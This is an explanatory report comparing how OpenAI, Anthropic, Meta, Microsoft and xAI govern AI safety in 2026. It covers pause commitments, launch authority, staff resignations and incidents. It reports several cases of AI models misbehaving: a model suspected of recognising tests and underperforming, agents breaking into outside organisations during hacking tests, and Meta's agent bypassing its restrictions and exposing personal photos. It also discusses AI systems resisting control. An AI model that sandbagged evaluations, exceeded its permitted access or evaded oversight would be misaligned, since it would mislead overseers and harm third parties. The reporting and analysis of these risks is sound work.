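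Outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model, and not all of their results matched OpenAI's. OpenAI's biology tests showed little progress since GPT-6 Astra, while Sequitur Research found large improvements. Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, suspects that the model recognised some tests and underperformed. This is a guess, though the safety report did include more signs that the model detected when it was being tested. If he is right, OpenAI cleared the model partly on scores that understated its abilities.

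OpenAI appears to have cleared GPT-6.2 under the existing Preparedness Framework, which leaves such decisions to the company's leadership. OpenAI was also under competitive pressure. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the next year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

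### Did safety staff stop the models?

These months can be read as showing that integrated safety staff stopped models when it mattered or, less generously, that OpenAI acted only after public harm and under outside pressure.

The less generous reading fits everything up to July 19. Staff had at least three chances to investigate further or stop the tests for good, but the tests continued until agents had attacked another company. The reading fits later events less well. OpenAI slowed Astra in August because of its own tests, and it never released GPT-6.1 to the public. The September pause followed an incident that OpenAI said it had found and contained.

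Some of the outside pressure on OpenAI came too late to explain the August pause. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena about the attack in the week of August 24, after the pause. However, TNW reported that members of Congress had already written to OpenAI demanding answers. By September the company had to satisfy state investigators and was telling other organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, which would have given managers good reason to be careful even if they had never thought about superintelligence.

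The attack most likely made OpenAI's leaders much more willing to act on bad test results, and the safety staff then had results to give them. This is an achievement for those staff, but it depends on the leaders staying alarmed. An unnamed source told Axios that the attack had begun to change how AI companies more widely think about scaling up safely (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). One source isn't enough to establish how deep that change went or how long it will last.

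OpenAI's internal records could better show which of the two readings is right. If someone asked for the hacking tests to stop in May or June and a manager refused, the problem was a lack of authority. If nobody asked, safety staff either did not see the danger or did not know about it. Dated recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group would show whether it proposed the August and September pauses or approved them after executives had decided.

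Judging OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 requires knowing the pass marks, when OpenAI set them, and how both models scored. If GPT-6.2 passed a standard that OpenAI had fixed before testing GPT-6.1, the safety staff upheld that standard for fifty days. But if OpenAI changed the standard during that time, the release date may have mattered more than the test result.

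## Anthropic: a company founded on the concern

Seven people left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 to build the same technology more carefully. On paper, Anthropic gives one officer and an independent trust more power over its models than the safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind have. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. It replaced that promise with a weaker one in February 2026, then paused work several times over the following months.

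### The split from OpenAI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was previously OpenAI's vice-president for research. According to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, he wrote most of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to developing powerful AI safely. Amodei (2026) recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he had worked on the risks of AI since 2016.

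The founders had also helped start the AI race they came to fear. Tom Brown was the lead author of OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the model behind the company's first commercial product. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led research that found language models improve predictably with more data and compute, which gave companies a reason to spend far more on both.

Accounts of the split differ. The founders worried that OpenAI under Altman was not on a path to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* gives the reason as concern about commercialisation, and others point to Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion in OpenAI. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei rejected both commercialisation and the Microsoft deal as explanations.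 He said there had been a lot of discussion about how to do the deal, but that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself and disagreed with how OpenAI went about such things.

Amodei had a senior job at OpenAI and had written its charter, but he concluded he could do more by leaving. His experience counts against Hassabis's view that a trusted insider can achieve more than formal rules.

### The founding argument

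Zarkesh (2026), who worked at Anthropic for almost two years, writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the company's founders believed the world would be better off if some of the people developing AGI understood its risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. He considers this belief sincere but now doubts that the world is better off because Anthropic exists.

The argument begins with the claim that others will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does. Amodei writes that when many actors can build it, much depends on how they do so, including how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a careful company doesn't stop the race by staying out of it.

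But a company that joins the race can speed it up. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic did this by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He also thinks it sped up Chinese developers through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He doesn't estimate the size of these effects. Even if AGI is certain to arrive eventually, a delay of a few years would give alignment researchers more time. The argument for joining can also be reused indefinitely. Altman used it in 2015 to justify a rival to Google, and Anthropic's founders later used it to justify a rival to OpenAI.

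Anthropic's founders also believed that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, because some failures don't appear in weaker ones. For example, a model can't behave differently in tests and in real use unless it can tell them apart. Critics can accept this and still object that researchers need access to such models, not a company that builds and sells them. The Superalignment team's trouble getting compute is some evidence for Anthropic's side, since it shows that a research group may receive little when someone else controls the processors. However, in September 2026, after Anthropic had had access to leading models for five years, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

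Anthropic has its best evidence for the last claim, that a careful company near the front can influence the others. Its Responsible Scaling Policy led OpenAI and DeepMind to write their own frameworks, as even Zvi, a critic, accepts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks then became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

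But Anthropic keeps this influence only while it stays near the frontier, so managers can argue on safety grounds against any precaution that would slow the company down. Zarkesh says Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. He was disturbed by how strong a case people needed for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind. This is the most damaging objection because it suggests that the founding argument can justify the behaviour the founders left OpenAI to avoid.

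### Who can stop a model

Anthropic's alignment researchers study whether a model has learned goals its developers did not intend. Interpretability researchers look for evidence of such goals inside the network. The Frontier Red Team tests new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and a safeguards research team develops defences against misuse.

These teams supply the evidence, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the power to hold back a model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer is a staff member who approves decisions to develop or release models on the basis of risk assessments, reviews major contracts, and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Every three to six months, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models. The officer and the chief executive then decide together whether the assessment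 is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead.

This is more authority than OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. The officer also interprets the policy where it is unclear. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The first two officers, McCandlish and then Kaplan from October 2024, were both founders. A founder risks less than an ordinary employee by contradicting the chief executive, but also has far more to lose if the company falls behind.

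The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside check on Anthropic, with five trustees who have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, as one of them. The trustees hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of Anthropic's directors. At first they could elect one of the five, rising over time to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

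After OpenAI's board fired Altman, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He said it couldn't, Time reported. A spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, even once it had chosen most of the directors. But the Trust can replace most of the board, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it designed the Trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a repeat of the Altman affair. If Israel was right, investors had less to fear, but the Trust would be a weak check on the chief executive.

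The Trust and the board must also both approve the Risk Report if Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model mainly because rivals' models already pose similar dangers. A company in a race is more likely to misuse this argument than any other. The main weakness of the rule is that executives prepare the report, so they have a large say in whether it depends on that argument. In April 2026 the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers.

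| Person or body | Main job | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, interpretability and safeguards teams | Study models and develop protections | Nothing under the policy |
| Frontier Red Team | Test models for dangerous abilities | Nothing under the policy |
| Responsible Scaling Officer | Carry out the policy | Development or release of a model, by withholding approval |
| Chief executive | Run the company | Development or release of a model |
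| Board | Supervise management and approve changes to the policy | Plans that rely on comparison with rivals' risks; can also dismiss the chief executive |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elect and remove most directors | Plans that rely on comparison with rivals' risks |

The Trust has not yet been tested by a public conflict like the one OpenAI's board lost in November 2023. The board only has to consult the Trust when it changes the policy, including the part that gives the Trust a say over Risk Reports.

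### The stock-market listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The listing valued the company at around $1.5 trillion and, together with related private share sales, raised more than $107 billion. Shareholders who want profits can press a company to weaken its safety policy, so Anthropic designed its shares to give public shareholders little control.

The Trust still elects and removes most of the directors. The seven founders jointly direct a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If every public shareholder wanted Anthropic to end a costly pause, they would have fewer votes than the founders and could not replace the Trust's directors.

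The listing therefore protects the founders from investors, but only the Trust can protect the public from a mistake by the founders. Because the Trust controls the board, Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from having an independent nominating and governance committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. She is a founder and the chief executive's sister. The board also has a safety and risk committee, with two members from outside the company: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

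According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders can lose control if the company that holds the special share has had fewer than three of them for 90 consecutive days. A 450-day transition would then begin, after which the share would be cancelled without payment. The filing also provides for a future in which the Trust's shares no longer exist. Directors would then still have to follow Anthropic's public-benefit purpose, but no outside body would choose most of them.

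Financial pressure can affect a company even when shareholders can't outvote its founders. *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic is unprofitable, has borrowed $6.2 billion and needs cash for more computing power. If a pause lowered the share price, raising that money would cost more. The founders sold more than 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price, in the listing, though *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (The Straits Times) reports that the company's leaders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The prospectus warns investors that Anthropic may put its mission ahead of their returns.

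### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. That condition concerned Anthropic's own models and safeguards, not what other companies were doing.

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy over the next two years. In October 2024 it disclosed small failures to follow the first version. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, which can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025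 it decided that its security for the third safety level did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Version 3 removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that Kaplan told TIME unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had also hoped that its policy would help create agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and that governments would act faster.

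The argument about competitors has merit, since a pause by one company might barely reduce the total risk. But Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It gave up a promise because keeping it might one day do harm, when it could have kept the promise and added an exception for that case.

The timing also gave critics reason for suspicion. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that it was becoming hard to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. The company rewrote its rules when one of them was close to applying. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic wanted to escape the rule, and the company published a report on Opus 4.6's potential for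 sabotage anyway.

Version 3 still contains two promises to delay. If Anthropic has a significant lead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors with such models can make a strong case for their safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good. But Anthropic needs clear evidence about its rivals before either promise applies, and companies keep much of that evidence secret. PC Gamer's report that Anthropic had replaced its references to pausing with softer language leaves out these promises.

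The definition of "highly capable" narrows the promises further. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI research has probably caused AI progress to double in speed. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so developers who normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year would have to achieve an 81-fold gain. In July 2026 Anthropic made clear that AI could greatly speed up research without meeting this test. If progress would have slowed by half without AI's help, and AI brought it back to the old pace, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the overall pace had not increased. By the time a model qualified, the company might have very little time to use a delay well.

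Zvi mainly objects that Anthropic broke promises that other people relied on, which makes it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He also credits the company for announcing the change before it broke the old rule in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the new version and was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thinks the specific promises were a mistake and that ambitious public goals work better.

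Those goals are in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as a set of aims it will grade in public, not as firm commitments. One goal was to find ways around its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, by January 2027, at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme had. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached this goal in October 2026. A dated goal can help a safety team get staff and money. But Anthropic chooses the goal and grades its own work, and missing the goal would not stop a release.

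Version 3 came out during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, on the day it was released, the defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use. Anthropic refused, though a company that wanted only to protect its business would probably have given way. Its leaders seem to have been willing to risk business for a principle they still believed in, and to have stopped believing in unilateral pauses.

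### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic's leaders soon had reason to pause, even though the old promise didn't require it. In late July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured hacking tests, some dating back to April. OpenAI had revealed its part in the Hugging Face attack about a week earlier. According to PBS, both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections.

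On August 31 Anthropic added that it had stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It was also moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, which took them away from improving its products in a fiercely competitive market. Only the security work bears directly on long-term risk, by making models harder to steal or misuse, so the transfer was not equivalent to adding 150 alignment researchers.

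Zarkesh describes two further steps that matter more for long-term risk. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next leading model and moved a "substantial number" of capabilities researchers to safety. He considers these meaningful sacrifices. He also credits the company for giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees.

On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Having new shareholders did not prevent this decision. Amodei announced the pause in an essay that also proposed principles for AI legislation.

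Anthropic was in a good position to pause, however, because it had recently released Claude Fable 5.2, which according to Zvi was three points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on one widely used index and level with it on another. Pausing general release hurts a company least just after it releases its best model, and will hurt Anthropic more as rivals catch up. The pause also leaves open how Anthropic uses new models internally, where they could do the most to speed up AI research or sabotage it.

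Neither of the promises in version 3 seems to have required these pauses. Anthropic had not announced a "highly capable" model, and with OpenAI so close behind, it could hardly claim a clear lead. It paused for other reasons, which an April 2026 update had clarified it could do. This supports Karnofsky's view that a company with the right motives doesn't need a rigid rule. It also means outsiders can't predict when Anthropic will pause next, or hold it to a standard if it doesn't.

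In October, Anthropic said that policies against releasing dangerous models might need to be paired with measures on the pace of research, and it planned to produce a framework by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh

Three employees who left Anthropic in 2026 explained their departures in public. Only one of them had worked mainly on safety.

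Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on February 9. Some headlines overstated his role by calling him the company's head of AI safety. In a letter quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, he said he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that were now in use. He warned that the world was in peril from AI, bioweapons and a series of connected crises. He planned to move back to the United Kingdom and perhaps study poetry.

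The passage that attracted most attention concerned "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Sharma wrote that he had seen this in himself and at Anthropic, where people faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name a decision he opposed. Version 3 of the policy appeared fifteen days after the letter, but nothing in the letter links it to the policy. Business Today reported on the letter a day after it appeared and noted that Anthropic had not commented.

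Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a post quoted in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible, and he had come to see this founding argument as part of the problem.

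Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (*Scoop*, 2026). This makes it unlikely that he was exaggerating the technology's power in order to raise the company's value, as people often suspect of such warnings. He also wrote that executives express more fear in private than to the press, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Outsiders can't check what he heard in private, but two senior colleagues supported much of what he said.

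Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals. He added that researchers had no reliable way to align their systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

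Staff at other companies have usually waited until they left to speak like this. Anthropic's policy bars it from imposing agreements that would discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, whereas former OpenAI staff once feared losing their equity if they criticised the company. The replies therefore show that Anthropic's staff can speak freely, but also that the people leading this research think it is not on course to succeed, while their employer continues to build more capable models.

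Anthropic generally answers this charge by arguing that safety and capability support each other. Its listing documents describe them as "mutually reinforcing", and Nolan reports that executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have argued that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better. That may be true of everyday behaviour, but Nolan adds that a more powerful model can do more damage when it goes wrong.

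Zarkesh had led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned around late August and published his letter on November 26, with an update on December 1. He remains confident that Amodei cares deeply about the world. But he worries that Anthropic justifies its speed by distrusting its competitors, which gives its staff a reason to keep thinking badly of them. The more responsible OpenAI seems, the harder it is to explain why Anthropic must stay ahead. He admits he did not see how far this had affected his own judgment until he left.

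Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text. Companies usually guard these figures because they show how fast their models are improving. If all the leading companies published them, they could use the figures to agree on a slower pace. Zarkesh sees OpenAI's move as an act of good faith, made with no guarantee that others would follow. He also concedes that the measure is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and that OpenAI may favour it for competitive reasons. Anthropic could therefore have good reasons to reject the idea, but its staff might struggle to distinguish them from a wish to stay ahead.

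Zarkesh also cites changes to Anthropic's safety policies under competitive pressure, including dropping the promise to pause and reversing a plan to end zero data retention. Under zero data retention, Anthropic doesn't keep business customers' data, which makes misuse harder to investigate, though customers have legitimate reasons to want privacy.

Zarkesh's claim that Anthropic has done more harm than good is very hard to test, because nobody knows how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without it. His account of the company's incentives is easier to check. It will look stronger if Anthropic keeps finding fault with every shared limit that would make it lose its lead. If Anthropic accepts such a limit, it will have done what its founders said a careful company would do.

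## Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Anthropic's founders designed the company's structure to reflect their fear of AI. At other companies, a leader's opinion of the danger is a poor guide to how the company handles it. Meta's best-known scientist dismissed the long-term concern for years, but Meta now has a written procedure for responding to a loss of control over an AI system. Elon Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade, yet his AI company, xAI, had only two or three people on its safety team for most of 2025.

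The table applies the four measures to each company, using what is public.

| Company | Staff | Compute | Reporting line | Launch authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A named safety team of unknown size | A promise of enough, with no figure | Head of safety reports to the chief AI officer, who also runs model development | Chief AI officer; unclear whether the head of safety can block a launch |
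| Microsoft | No figure at the superintelligence team's launch | No figure at launch | The team answers to Mustafa Suleyman; its safety staff's line is unknown | Executives responsible for AI governance |
| xAI | Two or three for most of 2025; recruiting since | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Over 50 in the whole company; no separate safety unit | Due to grow tenfold from an unknown base | Everyone works under Ilya Sutskever | No known procedure |

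### Meta

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He told the Financial Times in October 2023 that the debate about existential risk was very premature, because nobody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. A year later he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S."

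He thought language models learn too little about the physical world to reach human-level intelligence, so researchers would need new kinds of systems and could make them safe as they developed them. He also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. In his view, evolution gave that wish to some social animals, and a machine would have it only if engineers built it in.

The usual reply is that an AI system could be dangerous without any such wish. Almost any long task is easier to finish with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off, so a system with an ordinary goal might resist control to reach it. LeCun answered that engineers would build limits into the system's objectives. The disagreement is then about whether engineers could get those limits right before a serious failure.

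LeCun stopped running Meta's research lab day to day in 2018, so his opinion is weak evidence of company policy. Meta had no published framework for catastrophic risks until 2025. Its Responsible AI team, founded in 2019, worked on matters such as fairness and whether training data was varied enough. Business Insider reported that the team had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length before other departments adopted its proposals.

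In November 2023 The Information reported that Meta had broken up the team, moving most members to its generative AI products group and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible development across the company. The team dealt with present-day harms, though lists of closed safety teams often include it alongside OpenAI's Superalignment team. Its closure is evidence of how Meta treated internal critics of its products, but very weak evidence of what the company thought about superintelligence.

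Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, created Meta Superintelligence Labs in mid-2025 and put Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, in charge as chief AI officer. Jackson (2025), in *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division*, counted eleven recruits from other companies, seven of them from OpenAI. In August Meta split the group into four teams, none of which was a safety team. According to Built In's *Inside Meta Superintelligence Labs*, Wang's lab built the main models, another team did long-term research, and the other two handled products and infrastructure. Analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors saw superintelligence mainly as a route to better products and more advertising.

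A year later the group had a named safety team, the "Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team", which wrote Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) with the company's AI security team. In June 2026 Meta also hired three founders of the security start-up Virtue AI to work on protecting AI agents, according to Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026). Agent security has more to do with today's products than with superintelligence. There is no public headcount for any of these staff.

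Meta published its first framework for dangerous capabilities in February 2025, the same month as Microsoft and xAI. At a government summit in Seoul the year before, all three had promised to publish one by the next summit. That deadline explains the timing better than any change in their leaders' views. Meta's first version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In April 2026, a few months after LeCun left, Meta announced a second version that added loss of control.

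Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off an AI system that could have major effects on the world, and have no practical way to regain that power. Meta concentrates on two failures that would probably have to precede a catastrophe, rather than trying to list every possible one. The company might become unable to judge a model's safety before release, for instance because the model behaves differently during testing, or unable to monitor the model in use. In a footnote, Meta assumes that a loss of control would eventually lead to catastrophic harm, because the system would not always perform as intended. LeCun had argued against this kind of reasoning for years.

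A Director of Alignment and Risk carries out the framework and reports to the chief AI officer, Wang. Together they assign each model a risk level. Wang must ensure that the director has enough people, money and compute for state-of-the-art work. Meta gives no figure, so this promise is even harder to check than OpenAI's 20% pledge.

Meta's text is unclear about who can stop a launch. One passage lets either Wang or the director approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards, but under another, Wang must approve it. The director therefore probably can't release a model against Wang's wishes. It is unclear whether Wang can release one if the director objects. Wang also leads the lab that builds the models, so he has to weigh the director's warnings against his own plans.

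In its July report, Meta applied the framework to Muse Spark 1.1. Without safeguards, the model reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons, and Meta couldn't rule out the same level for hacking. Meta rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower and released the model with extra protections.

Some of the results behind the loss-of-control rating are hard to interpret. On a test of whether an AI agent will act against the organisation it works for, the score fell from 47.7 for the previous version to 1.1, where lower is safer. But on a test of how well a model understands its own situation, the score rose from 29.3 to 55.1. A model that understands its situation better may also be better at noticing when it is being tested, which Meta lists as a route to loss of control. It is therefore unclear from these scores whether the model's behaviour really improved.

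In September 2026 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to focus on safety and security. Muse is a personal agent that can send emails, sell a car or book travel for its user, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described it as an AI model. Paul reported for Reuters that Meta held the agent back in April and launched it on September 8. Meanwhile, Meta kept releasing its similarly named Muse Spark models.

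Vishal Shah, Meta's vice-president of AI products, told Reuters that the extra work had got the agent over "the minimum bar". Employees were still finding serious flaws that week. When one of them asked the agent to identify toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, it bypassed its restrictions and exposed personal photos. The delay of about five months shows that security concerns could hold up a launch at Meta even while competitors were also selling agents. But the danger was mostly to users' data and accounts, so the delay is little evidence of how Meta would treat a warning about loss of control.

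A week before the launch, Wang said in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) that Meta had "not yet had to pause" any work for safety reasons, though it had meaningfully increased its spending on safety and alignment. By then, one of Meta's models had broken into another company's systems during testing, after a contractor gave it internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work after similar incidents. Meta's incident may have been less serious, but Wang's remark means the company has not yet shown that it would stop a training run.

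Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta had committed most of its compute to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement. If kept, this commitment may slow the kind of research that most worries safety researchers. The statement doesn't include the safety team's share of compute.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped designers apply the company's responsible AI principles to products. Platformer reported that the team had about 30 members in 2020, that a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven, and that Microsoft laid off the rest in March 2023. At a meeting about the 2022 cuts, a vice-president told the team that Microsoft's top executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly.

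Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI over the previous six years. Both accounts can be accurate, because a company can employ more people to write and check rules while losing those who helped designers work out what the rules meant for a particular product. Like Meta's Responsible AI team, this team worked on present-day harms.

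Microsoft's tests of GPT-4 in India are better evidence about who could decide to launch a model. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review and approve major models before release. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied using the model in those tests, but later confirmed that it had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

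In November 2025 Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who had joined the company the year before. A new contract with OpenAI had just freed Microsoft to pursue AGI on its own. In his essay announcing the team, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman asked how anyone could contain, let alone align, a system designed to keep getting smarter than people, and wrote that nobody he had met had a reassuring answer.

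He proposed building systems with limited autonomy, often for particular fields such as medicine. A system that is superhuman only at diagnosing illness has fewer ways to escape control than one that can also write code and run a business. But general models have been so useful that developers often build specialist tools on top of them. To follow this plan, Microsoft would have to keep choosing the narrower system even when a broader one sold better.

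Suleyman told Bloomberg that December that Microsoft would not continue developing a system that might escape its control. Microsoft had made a similar promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, published nine months before the company formed its superintelligence team. The framework covers weapons, hacking and advanced autonomy, and commits Microsoft to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decisions, so Microsoft judges when the promise applies.

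The superintelligence team's early releases included models that transcribe speech, generate voices and make images. These are ordinary products, and they provide little evidence about whether Suleyman's limits would work on a far more capable system.

### xAI

Musk helped found OpenAI partly because he was afraid of what Google might do with AI. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He launched xAI the same month, according to Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026).

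At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyer implied that Musk worried more about safety when someone else was in charge. The lawyer had an obvious interest in making that claim, but xAI's safety staffing is a fair test of it because Musk has been in charge there.

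Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation, that xAI had two or three safety staff, citing two unnamed people. They also reported that OpenAI and other rivals had dozens of people on similar teams. The xAI team's job was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons with its chatbot, Grok. A team that small could hardly have done much research on loss of control as well.

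xAI then lost most of its known safety leaders. Three of the senior employees who oversaw product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced in early December 2025 that they were leaving. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led AI safety, followed in February 2026. Observer notes that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, remained an adviser. Hendrycks knows the subject well, but an outside adviser can't replace staff who work on the models every day.

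Former employees also say safety work had little standing at xAI. One told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company" and that Musk saw safety measures as censorship, according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Musk attributed some of the founders' departures to a restructuring meant to make the company faster.

*xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, sued the company in June 2026, claiming it had fired him for raising safety concerns. One of his concerns was that Grok might help spread information about weapons of mass destruction (Сизов, *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, 2026). These are one side's allegations, but they are consistent with the other accounts.

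The clearest evidence is that xAI added its image editor to X, the social network it had bought, in December even though safety staff at X had repeatedly told managers that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images. Siddiqui and colleagues report that these staff found it hard to work out which xAI team to contact. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images over eleven days. These harms have nothing to do with superintelligence, but a company that can't act on a warning this simple is unlikely to do better with a subtle one about a model's hidden goals.

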